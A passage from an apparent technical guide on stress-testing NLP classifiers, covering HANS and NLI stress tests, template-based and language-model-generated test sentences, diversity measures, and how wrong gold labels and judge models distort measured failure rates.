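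A complete clause from the premise is also an unbroken run of its words, and any such run overlaps with the premise. To separate the heuristics, McCoy and colleagues made sure that no second sentence in the overlap items was an unbroken run from the premise, and that none in the subsequence items was a complete clause. For each of the three heuristics, they wrote five types of sentence pair on which it succeeds and five on which it fails. HANS has 1,000 pairs of each type, for a total of 30,000.

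The word lists rule out some other explanations for an error. Any noun can plausibly be the subject or object of the verbs, so a classifier can't reject a second sentence because it is absurd, as it could with "The book read the student". Where an item depends on a particular use of a verb, such as *believed* followed by a clause, MNLI's training set contains that use of the verb at least 50 times.

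The four classifiers are BERT; DA, which does not use word order; ESIM, which processes the words in sequence; and SPINN, which receives a diagram of each sentence's grammar. The table gives accuracy in per cent. For the entailed pairs, accuracy is averaged across the three heuristics.

| Classifier | MNLI | HANS, entailed | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
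|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 95 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 97 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

Over all of HANS, BERT scores about 55% and DA about 50%. These scores look like guessing and don't show how often the classifiers answer *entailment*. Scores on the non-entailed pairs alone wouldn't be enough either, because a classifier that always answered *not entailment* would get them all right. Even scores on both the entailed and non-entailed pairs can't distinguish a classifier that uses word overlap from one that always answers *entailment*, because every pair in HANS has the overlap. The MNLI scores rule out the possibility that BERT and DA always answer *entailment*.

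Testing only entailed pairs or only non-entailed pairs can mislead, as a retraining experiment by McCoy and colleagues shows. They trained BERT on MNLI plus pairs like those in HANS, but left out a few types of pair. One was the entailed passive, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" followed by "The tourists supported the authors". BERT's accuracy on this type fell from 100% to 0%, probably because the added pairs included many passives with the opposite label. A tester who used only non-entailed passives might have concluded that the retraining had worked.

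### Stress tests made from counted errors

McCoy and colleagues started from heuristics that a classifier might plausibly learn, whereas Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, started from a model's errors. They sampled 100 errors from the best MNLI model of its kind and sorted them by apparent cause. They then generated a large test for each of six causes and ran six models on each test. The accuracies below are for the genres in MNLI's training set. The same models scored between 63.5% and 74.2% on the original pairs, and guessing gives 33%.

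| Cause | Share of errors | How the test changes existing sentences | Accuracy, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 29% | Adds "and true is true" to the second sentence | 47.2–58.3 |
| Negation | 13% | Adds "and false is not true" to the second sentence | 39.5–52.4 |
| Antonyms | 5% | Replaces a word with its opposite, as in "I love/hate the Cinderella story" | 6.3–36.4 |
| Numbers | 4% | Changes a quantity, or adds "more than" or "less than" | 21.2–31.3 |
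| Unequal length | 3% | Adds "and true is true" five times to the premise | 48.0–63.7 |
| Poor grammar or spelling | 3% | Misspells a word in the second sentence | 51.1–68.3 |

The remaining errors came from missing world knowledge (12%), ambiguous pairs (6%) and causes the researchers couldn't identify (26%).

The added phrases work like a template with a slot for an existing sentence. They don't change the gold label because they are always true. If *p* entails *h*, and *T* is always true, then *p* also entails "*h* and *T*". Adding *T* preserves contradiction and neutrality too.

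Antonyms caused only 5% of the errors but produced the lowest scores, so the share of errors was a poor guide to how badly the models would do. Other clues may help models with ordinary MNLI pairs that contain antonyms, and simple models averaged 67% on those pairs. The generated pairs differ by only one word, and on average 86.4% of the models' errors on them were *entailment* answers, as the word-overlap heuristic predicts.

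The negation test is less convincing. In the original errors, words such as *no* and *not* had led the model to answer *contradiction*. Adding "and false is not true" lowered accuracy by about 23 points on average, but the models wrongly answered *neutral* more often, not *contradiction*. Adding "and true is true", which contains no negation, lowered accuracy by about 17 points. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from adding unrelated words, though a tester who looked only at the failure rate would have attributed it to negation.

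### Newer models on the same tests

These results describe models from 2018 to 2020, but BERT is still in use and still has the weakness. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, found that BERT scored 84% on MNLI and 52% on HANS, where it answered *entailment* to 94.7% of the pairs. The two HANS figures imply that it was right on about 97% of the entailed pairs and 7% of the others. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT scored 9.5% on the non-entailed overlap pairs, although such scores vary widely between training runs.

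Prompted models do much better. In the tests by Min and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS without any solved examples. In *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning* (Honda and Oka, 2025), it scored 88% on HANS and 78% on the 2018 stress tests when given eight examples from SNLI. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o, so the old failure rates don't indicate how well current general models perform. The templates are still useful for testing these models, and researchers still write new ones, such as the sentiment templates in *SYNTHEVAL* (2024).

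### Stiff sentences and repeated frames

People seldom write sentences like "The senators paid in the office danced", one of the premises in HANS. A classifier may fail on such a sentence because its structure is strange, even if the classifier doesn't have the suspected weakness.

Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, tested how much a template's wording affects the measured bias. They took seven templates that other researchers had used to measure gender bias in sentiment classifiers and wrote 40 new versions with much the same meaning. For example, they changed "The situation makes PERSON feel EMOTION" to "PERSON is feeling EMOTION due to the situation". Of the 40 new versions, 13 changed the conclusion about bias. Most of these changes were between a significant bias and no significant bias, and only one reversed the direction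 of the bias.

Their entailment example is more striking. An earlier bias test used a single template with about two million fillings, all with the gold label *neutral*. The classifier answered *neutral* 11.4 percentage points less often for female words than for male ones. When Seshadri and colleagues put the template into the passive, the classifier answered *neutral* 17.5 points more often for female words. The large number of fillings made the original result precise, but the result still depended on the template's wording.

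The reason is that a classifier tends to treat all fillings of a frame alike, so they are not independent observations. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a formula by the survey statistician Leslie Kish for this problem:

design effect = 1 + ρ(*n* − 1),

where *n* is the number of fillings per frame and ρ is the correlation between results on the same frame. Dividing the number of items by the design effect shows how many independent items they are worth. If ρ is 0.5, the 150 sentences from one retracted-opinion template are worth about two. More fillings hardly help, because a frame can never be worth more than 1/ρ items.

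Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends computing the standard error, a measure of how far a score may be off by chance, with a formula that accounts for related questions. This correction tripled the standard error for one reading test with many questions per passage.

The effect is even larger for HANS. BERT's 16% on the non-entailed constituent pairs is the average of five types of pair, on which it scored 50%, 22%, 8%, 1% and 0%. If all 5,000 pairs were independent, the standard error would be about 0.5 points. Miller's formula, with each type as one group, gives about 8 points, so the 5,000 pairs give only about as much precision as 20 independent ones. This estimate is rough, because *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum. BERT's score is still clearly below 50%, but it is weak evidence of how BERT would do on a sixth type of pair.

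Repetition also makes a template easy to memorise. After Naik and colleagues trained a simple model on sentences with "and false is not true", its accuracy on the negation test rose from 51.4% to 68.9%. When the phrase was "green is not red" instead, accuracy was only 49.0%. McCoy and colleagues published HANS in 2019, so a newer model may have trained on its sentences. A tester checking such a model for the weakness HANS targets should write new frames.

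Templates have advantages over natural text. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), a survey, lists systematic coverage and control over the data among the strengths of purpose-built test sets, while ordinary collections have the advantage of natural language. A good template determines the label of each sentence it produces, and a control sentence can use the same frame, so that the test and control sentences are equally stilted.

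Crowd workers found the HANS sentences difficult and were right only 76% of the time, but their accuracy was almost the same on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%). BERT scored 97% on entailed pairs and 12% on non-entailed pairs. Awkward wording might explain a general drop in accuracy, but it can't easily explain why nearly all of BERT's errors are on non-entailed pairs.

The stress tests with added phrases have no such control, because the original sentences lack the odd phrase. People still gave the expected label for 91% of the pairs with "and true is true", so the phrase doesn't make the task much harder for them. But it may confuse a classifier that has never seen anything like it.

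The best remedy is to write more frames that differ from one another, rather than more fillings. *Multilingual CheckList* (2022) measures this variety by comparing the sentences from each template with those from all the others. If ρ is 0.5, ten varied frames with 15 fillings each are equivalent to about 19 independent sentences, compared with about two for a single frame with 150 fillings.

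## Writing test sentences with a language model

A language model can quickly write the varied sentences that are hard to get from templates. But a sentence it generates may have the wrong label or not fit the failure hypothesis, whereas a template fixes the label of every sentence it produces. The tester spends less time writing sentences and more time describing the sentences they want and rejecting unsuitable ones.

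### From a hypothesis to a prompt

The condition in the failure hypothesis becomes the main instruction, and the rulings on unclear cases become restrictions. For retracted opinions, the prompt could be:

> Write six pairs of sentences that people might post in online reviews of TOPIC. In sentence A of each pair, the writer mentions an opinion they used to have and makes clear that they no longer have it. Don't write about someone else's opinion, or about a thing that got better or worse. In sentence B, the writer mentions the same old opinion and makes clear that they still have it. Change as little else as possible. In three pairs, the old opinion is positive, and at least one of the A sentences states the new opinion. In the other three, the old opinion is negative, and all the A sentences state the new opinion. After each sentence, label the writer's present opinion *positive* or *negative*.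 Use a different sentence structure for each pair, and use "used to" in only one pair.

The B sentences are the control items. The tester runs the prompt once for each topic on a list, such as restaurants, novels, dentists and running shoes. Twenty topics give 120 pairs.

The prompt doesn't mention a classifier. If it did, the generator might add sarcasm or misspellings to fool the classifier, and the tester couldn't tell which difficulty caused an error. The prompt also leaves out sentences that the source model got wrong, because the generator would probably imitate them. The new sentences would then test those particular errors more than the hypothesis.

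### Which candidates to reject

The table shows some sentences that a generator might return for this prompt.

| Candidate | Stated label | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A: At twenty I thought this novel was a masterpiece. Rereading it, I find it hollow. | Negative | Keep |
| A: This bakery made a lovely rye loaf until the new owners ruined it. | Negative | Reject: the bread changed, and the writer still thinks the old loaf was lovely |
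| A: My brother raved about this phone for months, and now he can't stand it. | Negative | Reject: the opinion is someone else's |
| A: I used to find this dentist rough, but I've changed my mind. | Positive | Reject: the writer may now find the dentist merely acceptable |
| A: I expected to hate these shoes, and they're brilliant. | Positive | Reject: the writer withdraws an expectation, which needs its own hypothesis |
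| B: I thought the hotel was charming, and I still think the lobby is. | Positive | Reject: the control item hints that the writer has gone off the rest of the hotel |

If one sentence of a pair is rejected, the tester drops the other too, so that the test and control items stay matched. The people who sort the candidates shouldn't see the classifier's answers, because they may be more lenient towards a doubtful sentence that the classifier got wrong.

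Irrelevant items can make a real weakness look smaller than it is. If 30% of the test items don't meet the condition being tested, and the classifier fails on 60% of the relevant items but only 5% of the others, the measured failure rate is 43.5%. Irrelevant items can also exaggerate a weakness if they are difficult for some other reason.

A program can do part of the work of separating valid test sentences from invalid ones. *TestAug* (Yang, Haque and colleagues, 2022) extends CheckList's tests with GPT-3. Each prompt briefly describes a kind of sentence, such as a negative sentence with a negated positive word, and gives three examples from CheckList. GPT-3 then writes another. Two of the researchers judged 30 to 50 of the generated items for each description. If at least 90% were valid, or 80% for entailment, they expected later ones to be valid too. Otherwise, they collected at least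 100 valid and 100 invalid items and trained a RoBERTa model, the *validity classifier*, to tell them apart.

The validity classifiers were more than 90% accurate on sentiment and more than 80% accurate on entailment. Suppose 60 of 200 candidates are invalid and a filter classifies 90% of each kind correctly. It keeps 126 valid items and 6 invalid ones, so the invalid share falls from 30% to under 5%. It also discards 14 valid items, which may well be the most unusual ones. If the tester is examining a RoBERTa classifier, a RoBERTa filter may make errors on the same sentences.

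The filter needs a few hundred human judgments for each difficult description. That is worthwhile for a test suite that will grow for years, but for a single hypothesis with 120 pairs, it is easier to read every pair.

### Generating and selecting in a loop

The prompt above produces one batch. AdaTest, a tool that Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022) introduced in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, instead uses the classifier's answers to decide what the generator writes next:

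1. The user opens a topic, such as negated praise, with a few sentences and an answer that the classifier should not give, such as *positive*.
2. AdaTest puts seven sentences from the topic into a prompt as a plain list, and GPT-3 adds another. AdaTest repeats this until it has many suggestions, typically 25 to 150.
3. AdaTest runs the classifier on the suggestions and sorts them by how strongly the classifier favours the forbidden answer.
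4. The user reads the top few, adds the valid ones to the topic and ignores the rest.
5. The next prompt draws on the enlarged topic. It favours sentences that the classifier fails or nearly fails, and puts the worst failures last, where they influence GPT-3 most.

A user can find failures this way even when starting with sentences that the classifier gets right. One user began with "This is not good", which Microsoft's sentiment classifier gave a *positive* score of 0. The score rose to 0.28 for "I didn't think the pizza was any good" and to 0.94 for "I didn't think the eggs were very good".

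The user has to reject some of GPT-3's suggestions because they drift off topic. For example, one prompt for negated praise included "I thought this was great, but it was not" and "I expected to love this, but I did not". GPT-3 continued the list with "This movie was not as good as I expected", but someone who writes that may still have liked the film.

Ribeiro and Lundberg compared AdaTest with CheckList in a study of ten people with experience in machine learning. Each person tested Microsoft's sentiment classifier and GPT-2, which suggested the next word of a text. They had eight minutes per task and started with four sentences that the model handled correctly. After the researchers removed invalid tests and near-duplicates, people had found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. Some failures depended on tiny differences in wording. The classifier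 correctly labelled "I really liked this place" as positive, but "I really like this place" as neutral.

Failures per minute is a good measure for someone looking for bugs. It doesn't show how often the classifier fails on negated praise in general, because users see only the suggestions most likely to fail.

A second study shows that the choice of tester also matters. Twenty-four people without technical training looked for harmless political opinions that a classifier marked as toxic. People were half as likely to say they might post a comment written for their political side when the tester came from the other side. A generator that imitates a group could also write sentences its members wouldn't, so someone who knows the group should read them.

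### Adding hypotheses to the loop

AdaTest's users steer the generator mainly by choosing examples, and they can't tell it what the examples have in common. In *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) therefore added a text box for requests in ordinary language. They called the result AdaTest++ and watched six experts on algorithmic bias use an early version of it.

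The experts often formed a hypothesis from a single error. One noticed that a sentiment classifier labelled "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" positive, and suspected that it failed whenever good news came before bad. Another reached a similar hypothesis from "They give their best effort, but they are always late", and tested it by keeping the first half of the sentence and asking the generator to complete it with different mild faults.

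Rastogi and colleagues turned such requests into five reusable prompts. A user can ask for sentences about a given feature, sentences containing a given phrase, completions of a sentence frame, variations on selected sentences, or a list of topics to explore. AdaTest++ also lets users mark a result "Not Sure" when the right label is debatable.

Six people from industry then used the finished tool for half an hour each. The three who tested a sentiment classifier found an average of 27.6 failures. About 12 came from AdaTest's original method of prompting with examples, 10 from prompts that named a feature or phrase, and 6 from sentences they wrote themselves. None came from sentence frames. With so few people, these results show only that prompts naming a feature or phrase can find failures about as well as examples can.

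The study also showed why the prompt should ask for a matched control with every test item. One person who suspected bias against Mormons asked only for sentences that showed it, with no similar sentences for comparison. Two people testing a question-answering model's arithmetic didn't save the questions it got right. Both omissions make a hypothesis look stronger than it is.

### Do the sentences reach the weakness?

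In *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2025) tested whether sentences written from hypotheses can help repair a classifier. They fine-tuned BERT and Llama 2 7B on IMDB, MRPC and QNLI. In MRPC, the model judges whether two news sentences mean the same thing, and in QNLI, whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

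The researchers collected errors that the classifiers made with a confidence of at least 0.65. To get more of these errors, they used two programs that search for small edits that change a classifier's answer. TextFooler replaces words with similar ones, and DeepWordBug changes individual characters.

GPT-3.5 Turbo then wrote hypotheses about the errors in two ways. In *abstraction*, it compared the original text with the edited one and described what might have caused the error. For example, after an edit changed "sad" to "dejected" and the classifier labelled the text *positive*, the hypothesis was that uncommon words cause the classifier to make errors. In *extrapolation*, GPT-3.5 Turbo proposed a different possible cause on the same subject, to find weaknesses that no known error had revealed. It then wrote a new labelled text from each hypothesis. In a parallel experiment, crowd workers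 did all three jobs.

The researchers added the new texts to the training data, increasing it by 2%, and retrained the classifiers. For comparison, they retrained them on the same number of known errors with corrected labels. The table gives the average reduction in confident errors on edited test texts, in per cent, across both classifiers and both editing programs.

| Dataset | Corrected errors | Model-written texts | Human-written texts |
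|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 8.1 | 23.8 | 18.7 |
| MRPC | 6.2 | 27.7 | 43.7 |
| QNLI | 9.6 | 18.8 | 2.6 |
| All three | 8.0 | 23.4 | 21.7 |

The paper's introduction and the 2024 preprint of the same title both give overall reductions of 22.37% for model-written texts and 15.78% for human-written ones. However, the detailed results in the published paper average 23.43% and 21.68%, so the generator's advantage over people is under two points. People did much better on MRPC, but several misunderstood the QNLI task, and in one setting their texts increased the number of confident errors. The generator cost $46, compared with $1,072 for the human writers.

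These figures measure the effect of retraining, not how often the original classifiers failed on the new texts, which is what a tester needs to know. The experiment also didn't include texts that the generator wrote without a hypothesis. In the DiScErN experiments, such texts accounted for most of the improvement, so the hypotheses may explain only part of the improvement here.

A classifier can also make fewer confident errors while making almost as many errors overall. After retraining on model-written texts, BERT made 34% fewer confident errors on IMDB reviews edited by TextFooler, but its accuracy on those reviews rose only from 10.18% to 10.44%.

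The automatic filters are weak too. They require at least 40 characters and a minimum similarity to texts in the training data, so a sentence can pass with a wrong label or no connection to its hypothesis. One hypothesis attributed a failure to the uncommon word "despairing", and the generator wrote a sentence about "despairing farmers" whose crops were dying. The sentence contains the word but expresses no opinion, so it is a poor test of whether the classifier recognises opinions.

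In an experiment reported in an appendix, Lippmann and colleagues created weaknesses deliberately so that they would know the correct hypothesis. They removed IMDB reviews containing selected positive and negative words from the training data, then trained an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that starts without any knowledge of language. The researchers wrote accurate descriptions of the resulting weaknesses, and a language model used those descriptions to write new training texts.

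| Training data | Confident errors before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 25,000 reviews | 1,725 | 784 | 55% |
| 2,500 reviews chosen at random | 3,785 | 2,593 | 31% |
| Reviews with listed positive words removed | 4,607 | 1,201 | 74% |
| Reviews with listed negative words removed | 4,394 | 845 | 81% |
| Reviews with words from both lists removed | 9,231 | 2,331 | 75% |

The most useful comparison is with the 2,500 random reviews, because the deliberately weakened models had about the same amount of training data. The weakened models' confident errors fell more than twice as much. This is fairly good evidence that a language model can write relevant texts when the hypothesis is right. It doesn't show that a model can find the right hypothesis, since the researchers already knew which words they had removed. Again, accuracy changed by less than one point, and the edits changed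 the classifier's answer almost as often as before.

### Keeping the sentences varied

A language model may write hundreds of sentences that are the same few with different nouns. In one TestAug prompt, the examples included "No one appreciates that airline", and GPT-3 added "No one appreciates that air traffic controller". Like repeated fillings of a template, such sentences together count as only a few independent items.

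*Self-BLEU* is a common measure of repetition. It uses BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 that rises as a sentence shares more short word sequences with other sentences. For a set of *N* sentences,

Self-BLEU = (1/*N*) × the sum over all sentences of BLEU(sentence, all the others).

A lower Self-BLEU score means more varied wording. On sentiment, TestAug's sentences scored 0.634 and CheckList's scored 0.853. On entailment, the scores were much closer, at 0.430 for TestAug and 0.454 for CheckList. Self-BLEU doesn't detect repeated ideas, so twenty differently worded complaints about cold soup would still get a low score.

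Examples in the prompt are one cause of repetition. Lippmann and colleagues left them out because they made the generated texts too similar. TestAug needed examples to get items in the right format, and the experts who used AdaTest++ found an example helpful when a description was hard to follow. Current models follow instructions much better than GPT-3 did, so a tester can start without examples and add one or two varied ones if the generated sentences don't fit the condition.

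Ribeiro and Lundberg used several other methods to keep AdaTest's suggestions varied. AdaTest prompts the language model for one sentence at a time, because sentences generated in a long list tend to converge on one subject. It avoids putting similar examples in the same prompt, and randomly skips some of the worst failures so that they don't appear in every prompt.

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that makes variety part of the search. It tests general language models on questions with checkable answers, and the generator can search the web or run code to find the right answer. The system divides its effort between *macro* and *micro* search. *Macro* search groups the questions asked so far, shows the generator one from each group and requests a question on a different topic. *Micro* search makes small changes to an existing question, such as replacing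 a name.

Within each kind, ProbeLLM chooses which question to develop next by the score

*p* + β × √(log *N*ₚ / *N*).

Here *p* is the share of failures among the new questions developed from this one, *N* is the number of such questions, and *N*ₚ is the same count for the question one step earlier in the search. The first term is larger for questions that have led to failures, and the second is larger for questions the search has hardly tried. A larger β gives more weight to the second term.

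A tester with a fixed hypothesis can use the macro step without the score. After each batch, the tester shows the generator a few accepted sentences that differ from one another and asks for new ones that meet the same condition but differ from all of these in subject and structure. Using two or three generators also helps, though language models share some writing habits.

### Searches that keep only failures

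AdaTest and ProbeLLM search for inputs that a model gets wrong, so the failure rates they produce are too high to describe the model's usual behaviour. In ProbeLLM's tests, twelve models answered between 31% and 90% of the generated questions wrongly, depending on the model and the starting benchmark. These figures show how well the search works, but don't estimate how often a model fails on a given kind of question.

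A filter can cause the same problem. In *AutoTestForge* (2025), Xing, Ma and colleagues had language models write whole templates with their labels and word lists, so that people don't have to write the templates. Five trained classifiers then label each sentence, and if all five agree with its stated label, the system discards it as too easy. On four sentiment classifiers, the average failure rate was 30.89%, compared with 17.75% for TestAug and 15.97% for CheckList.

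This comparison favours AutoTestForge. It keeps a sentence in its final set only if at least one of five classifiers disagrees with the label, so the five must fail on at least 20% of the set on average. Two of these five are also among the four classifiers that the researchers tested. The filter is also likely to keep sentences with wrong labels, because good classifiers disagree with those.

Failures from a search are still useful for forming hypotheses. Huang and colleagues group similar failures and give a language model some typical ones from each group. They add a few from the edge of the group, each paired with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly. The language model then describes what the failures have in common, and the correct answers help it avoid a description that is too broad. However, in one comparison of five models, 32% to 51% of each model's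 failures didn't belong to any group.

A tester could do the same with AdaTest's failures on retracted opinions, comparing each with a similar sentence that the classifier got right. If the classifier fails only when the writer doesn't state the new opinion, the tester should add that to the condition. The tester then writes a new prompt from the revised hypothesis and keeps every sentence that passes the checks, including those the classifier gets right.

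## Checking that the labels are right

If an item's gold label is wrong, a correct answer from the classifier counts as a failure. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that even in ten standard test sets, at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average. The error rate may well be higher for new test sentences, because a sentence that could confuse a classifier can also confuse the person or program that labels it.

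### Four grounds for a gold label

| Ground | Where the label comes from | How it usually goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | The tester fixes the label before the sentence exists, in a template or a prompt | The sentence doesn't mean what the tester intended |
| Human annotators | Several people read the sentence and vote | They are careless, misunderstand the instructions or really disagree |
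| Judge model | A language model reads the sentence and labels it | It makes the same mistake as the generator |
| Relation between two inputs | There is no label; the tester predicts how the answer should change, or not change, after an edit | The edit changes the meaning too much or too little, or both answers are wrong |

An intended label is much less reliable when a language model writes the test sentence than when a template produces it, because the label reflects only what the tester asked for, and the model may have written something else.

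Human annotators are the usual standard, since sentiment and entailment labels describe how people understand a text. But their answers depend on how the tester asks. In *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022), crowd workers rechecked IMDB reviews whose labels a program had flagged as doubtful. Revising the procedure raised their agreement from 0.131 to 0.464 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A tester who gets low agreement should therefore check the instructions before blaming the sentences.

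### "I don't think this book is awful"

A template that treats negation as a reversal would label this sentence *positive*. Many readers would hesitate to agree, because the speaker may think the book is merely passable.

Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues studied shorter phrases of this kind in *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives* (2024). They asked 78 people to rate phrases such as "not bad" and "really not good" on scales between two opposites, such as bad and good. Across six scales, people placed negated adjectives nearer the middle than the plain opposites, so "not bad" meant less than "good". Ratings of negated phrases also varied more. A second group of 55 people, who received no feedback on their ratings, gave the same result. The phrases had no context, and "I don't think" may weaken the claim further, so the experiment doesn't settle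 how to label the sentence about the book. But it is good evidence against labelling every negated criticism as praise.

Adding annotators won't help if the sentence has no firm label. If the only choices are *positive* and *negative*, most people will probably choose *positive* because *negative* fits worse. If they can also choose *neutral*, they may disagree. A judge model will return one label in both cases, which hides the ambiguity unless the prompt also allows the answer "unclear".

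The tester can still use the sentence by accepting both *positive* and *neutral* and counting only *negative* as a failure. This works when the failure hypothesis predicts a particular wrong answer, such as *negative* from a classifier that ignores the negation. The tester can also compare two inputs. Whatever the right label is, the classifier's score should be more positive for "I don't think this book is awful" than for "I think this book is awful".

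### Entailment pairs that divide careful people

In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (2020), Nie, Zhou and Bansal tested how far the gold labels of SNLI and MNLI, which are majority votes of five people, can be trusted. They built a dataset called ChaosNLI by collecting 100 new labels for each of 3,113 sentence pairs on which only three of the five people had agreed.

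For some pairs, the old label was wrong. One premise describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the second sentence is "A woman is listening to music." Three of the original five people chose *entailment*, but 93 of the 100 new people chose *neutral*, since she may be listening to something else or to nothing. The new majority differed from the old one for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. These changes alone affect 3.8% of the full SNLI development set and 5.1% of the full MNLI development set.

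Other pairs have no single right label. In one pair, the premise describes a person gliding with a huge parachute, and the second sentence says the person is "falling to safety". Fifty people chose *entailment* and fifty chose *neutral*. On such pairs, even the majority label from 100 people can change when different people vote. When Nie and colleagues had another 100 people label a sample from each dataset, the two majorities matched on 94% of the SNLI pairs and 86% of the MNLI pairs.

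BERT, RoBERTa and the other models in the study were right on about 90% of the pairs with the most human agreement and about 50% of those with the least. Most of the errors the models shared were on pairs that people disagreed about. Two classifiers can therefore fail on the same pairs because their labels are debatable, even if the classifiers share no weakness.

To separate mistakes from real disagreement, a tester can ask annotators to explain their labels. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) had annotators explain each label they gave, then judge whether each label and its explanation were valid. If people reject the explanation, the label was probably a mistake. If they accept explanations for two different labels, the sentence pair is ambiguous. GPT-4 was the best automatic method at distinguishing mistakes from real disagreement, but people were better.

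A majority vote doesn't reveal ambiguity, because an odd number of readers choosing between two labels will always produce a majority, even if readers in general are evenly divided. Requiring unanimity helps, because three readers all agree on an evenly divided item only one time in four, and five readers one time in sixteen. But unanimity also rejects good items. If 90% of people would choose the same label, three readers are unanimous 73% of the time and five readers 59%. New items are easy to write, so a tester can usually accept this loss. The tester should report how many items the rule removed, because the results then apply only to clear cases.

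### What wrong labels do to a failure rate

Suppose that there are two labels, that the classifier's true failure rate is *f*, and that a share *e* of the gold labels is wrong, independently of the classifier's errors. The classifier's answer differs from the gold label in two situations:

- the classifier is wrong and the label is right, with probability *f*(1 − *e*)
- the classifier is right and the label is wrong, with probability (1 − *f*)*e*.

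When both are wrong, they agree, because there are only two labels. Adding the two probabilities gives

observed failure rate = *f* + *e* − 2*ef*.

If *f* is 2% and *e* is 6%, the observed rate is 7.8%, almost four times the true one. The table shows how 6% wrong labels affect other failure rates.

| True failure rate | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0% |
| 2% | 7.8% |
| 20% | 23.6% |
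| 60% | 58.8% |

With two labels, wrong labels pull the measured failure rate towards 50%. They hardly change the rate for a severe weakness, but they can account for most of the failures measured for a mild one. With three labels, the result is nearly the same when the failure rate and the share of wrong labels are both low.

Control items remove much of this distortion if their labels are wrong as often as the test labels. The observed gap between test and control items is then the true gap multiplied by 1 − 2*e*, or 88% of it when *e* is 6%. But test items are usually harder to label, which can create a false gap. If 6% of the test labels and 1% of the control labels are wrong, a classifier that fails on 2% of both kinds will appear to fail on 7.8% of the test items and 3.0% of the control items, a gap of 4.8 points caused entirely by wrong labels.

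A tester who knows *e* can solve the formula for the true rate:

*f* = (observed failure rate − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a more general correction for a judge that marks answers right or wrong. Suppose it accepts a share *q*₁ of the right answers, rejects a share *q*₀ of the wrong ones, and marks a share *p* of all answers as right. Then

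true accuracy = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

If *q*₀ and *q*₁ both equal 1 − *e*, this gives the same result as the formula above. People have to check a sample of the judge's decisions to estimate *q*₀ and *q*₁. When the judge is poor, the denominator is small, so slight errors in these estimates change the result a lot.

A correction that works for one classifier may also not work for another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends reporting whether the same human-checked sample was used for every model, because a judge's error rates can differ between models. This matters when a tester compares a source model with a target model.

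The correction also fails when label errors and classifier errors coincide. For example, a generator may mistake withdrawn praise for praise and label the sentence *positive*. A classifier with the same weakness will then pass the item, while a better classifier will fail it. Only someone who reads the sentence can find the wrong label.

### How wrong labels imitate a shared weakness

Suppose two classifiers each fail on 2% of items and their errors are independent. Both are wrong on only 0.04% of items. But if 6% of the labels are wrong, the share of items on which both appear to fail is

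(1 − *e*)*f*² + *e*(1 − *f*)² = 0.04% + 5.76% = 5.8%.

The tester sees two failure rates of 7.8% and would expect both classifiers to fail on 0.078 × 0.078, or 0.6%, of items by chance. The overlap is nearly ten times that because of wrong labels, which account for more than 99% of the joint failures. The tester could mistake this overlap for strong evidence of a shared weakness. Adding a third classifier of the same quality hardly helps, since all three would appear to fail on 5.6% of items.

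In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation* (2026), Fortuna and Bertalanič asked 15 language models 529 questions about quantities that people can only estimate. They found that different models tended to err on the same questions and in the same direction. A faulty answer key could have caused this, so they audited the key. They flagged a question when the models' answers were close together but differed from the key by a factor of about 30 or more.

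This rule flagged 29 questions (5.5%). Only four had answers the researchers could check independently, and the models were right on all four. Most of the others were badly posed. Yet removing all 29 reduced the models' typical shared error by only 5.3%, so the answer key was not the main cause. By contrast, correcting the labels in the example with the two classifiers would remove almost the whole overlap.

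A tester can use the same method to find doubtful labels, but not to decide which ones to change, because models that share a real weakness also agree with one another and disagree with the label. Fortuna and Bertalanič could safely drop the flagged questions because removing any real shared errors among them would only have lowered the remaining error, and most of it was still there. A tester who dropped flagged items could delete the evidence for the failure hypothesis, so people have to read those items.

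### How far to trust a judge model

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Truth or Twist?*, compared how judge models and people assess label-changing edits made by generators. The usual measure of success is the *label flip rate*,

label flip rate = edited texts whose correct label differs from the original label / all edited texts.

Someone has to decide the correct label of each edited text. Five generators, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, edited texts from SST-2, SNLI and AG News using two prompting methods, and fifteen judge models labelled the results. The researchers also recruited 90 native English speakers and took a sample of 45 texts for each combination of generator, method and dataset. At least two of the recruits labelled each sampled text. Their agreement was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55.

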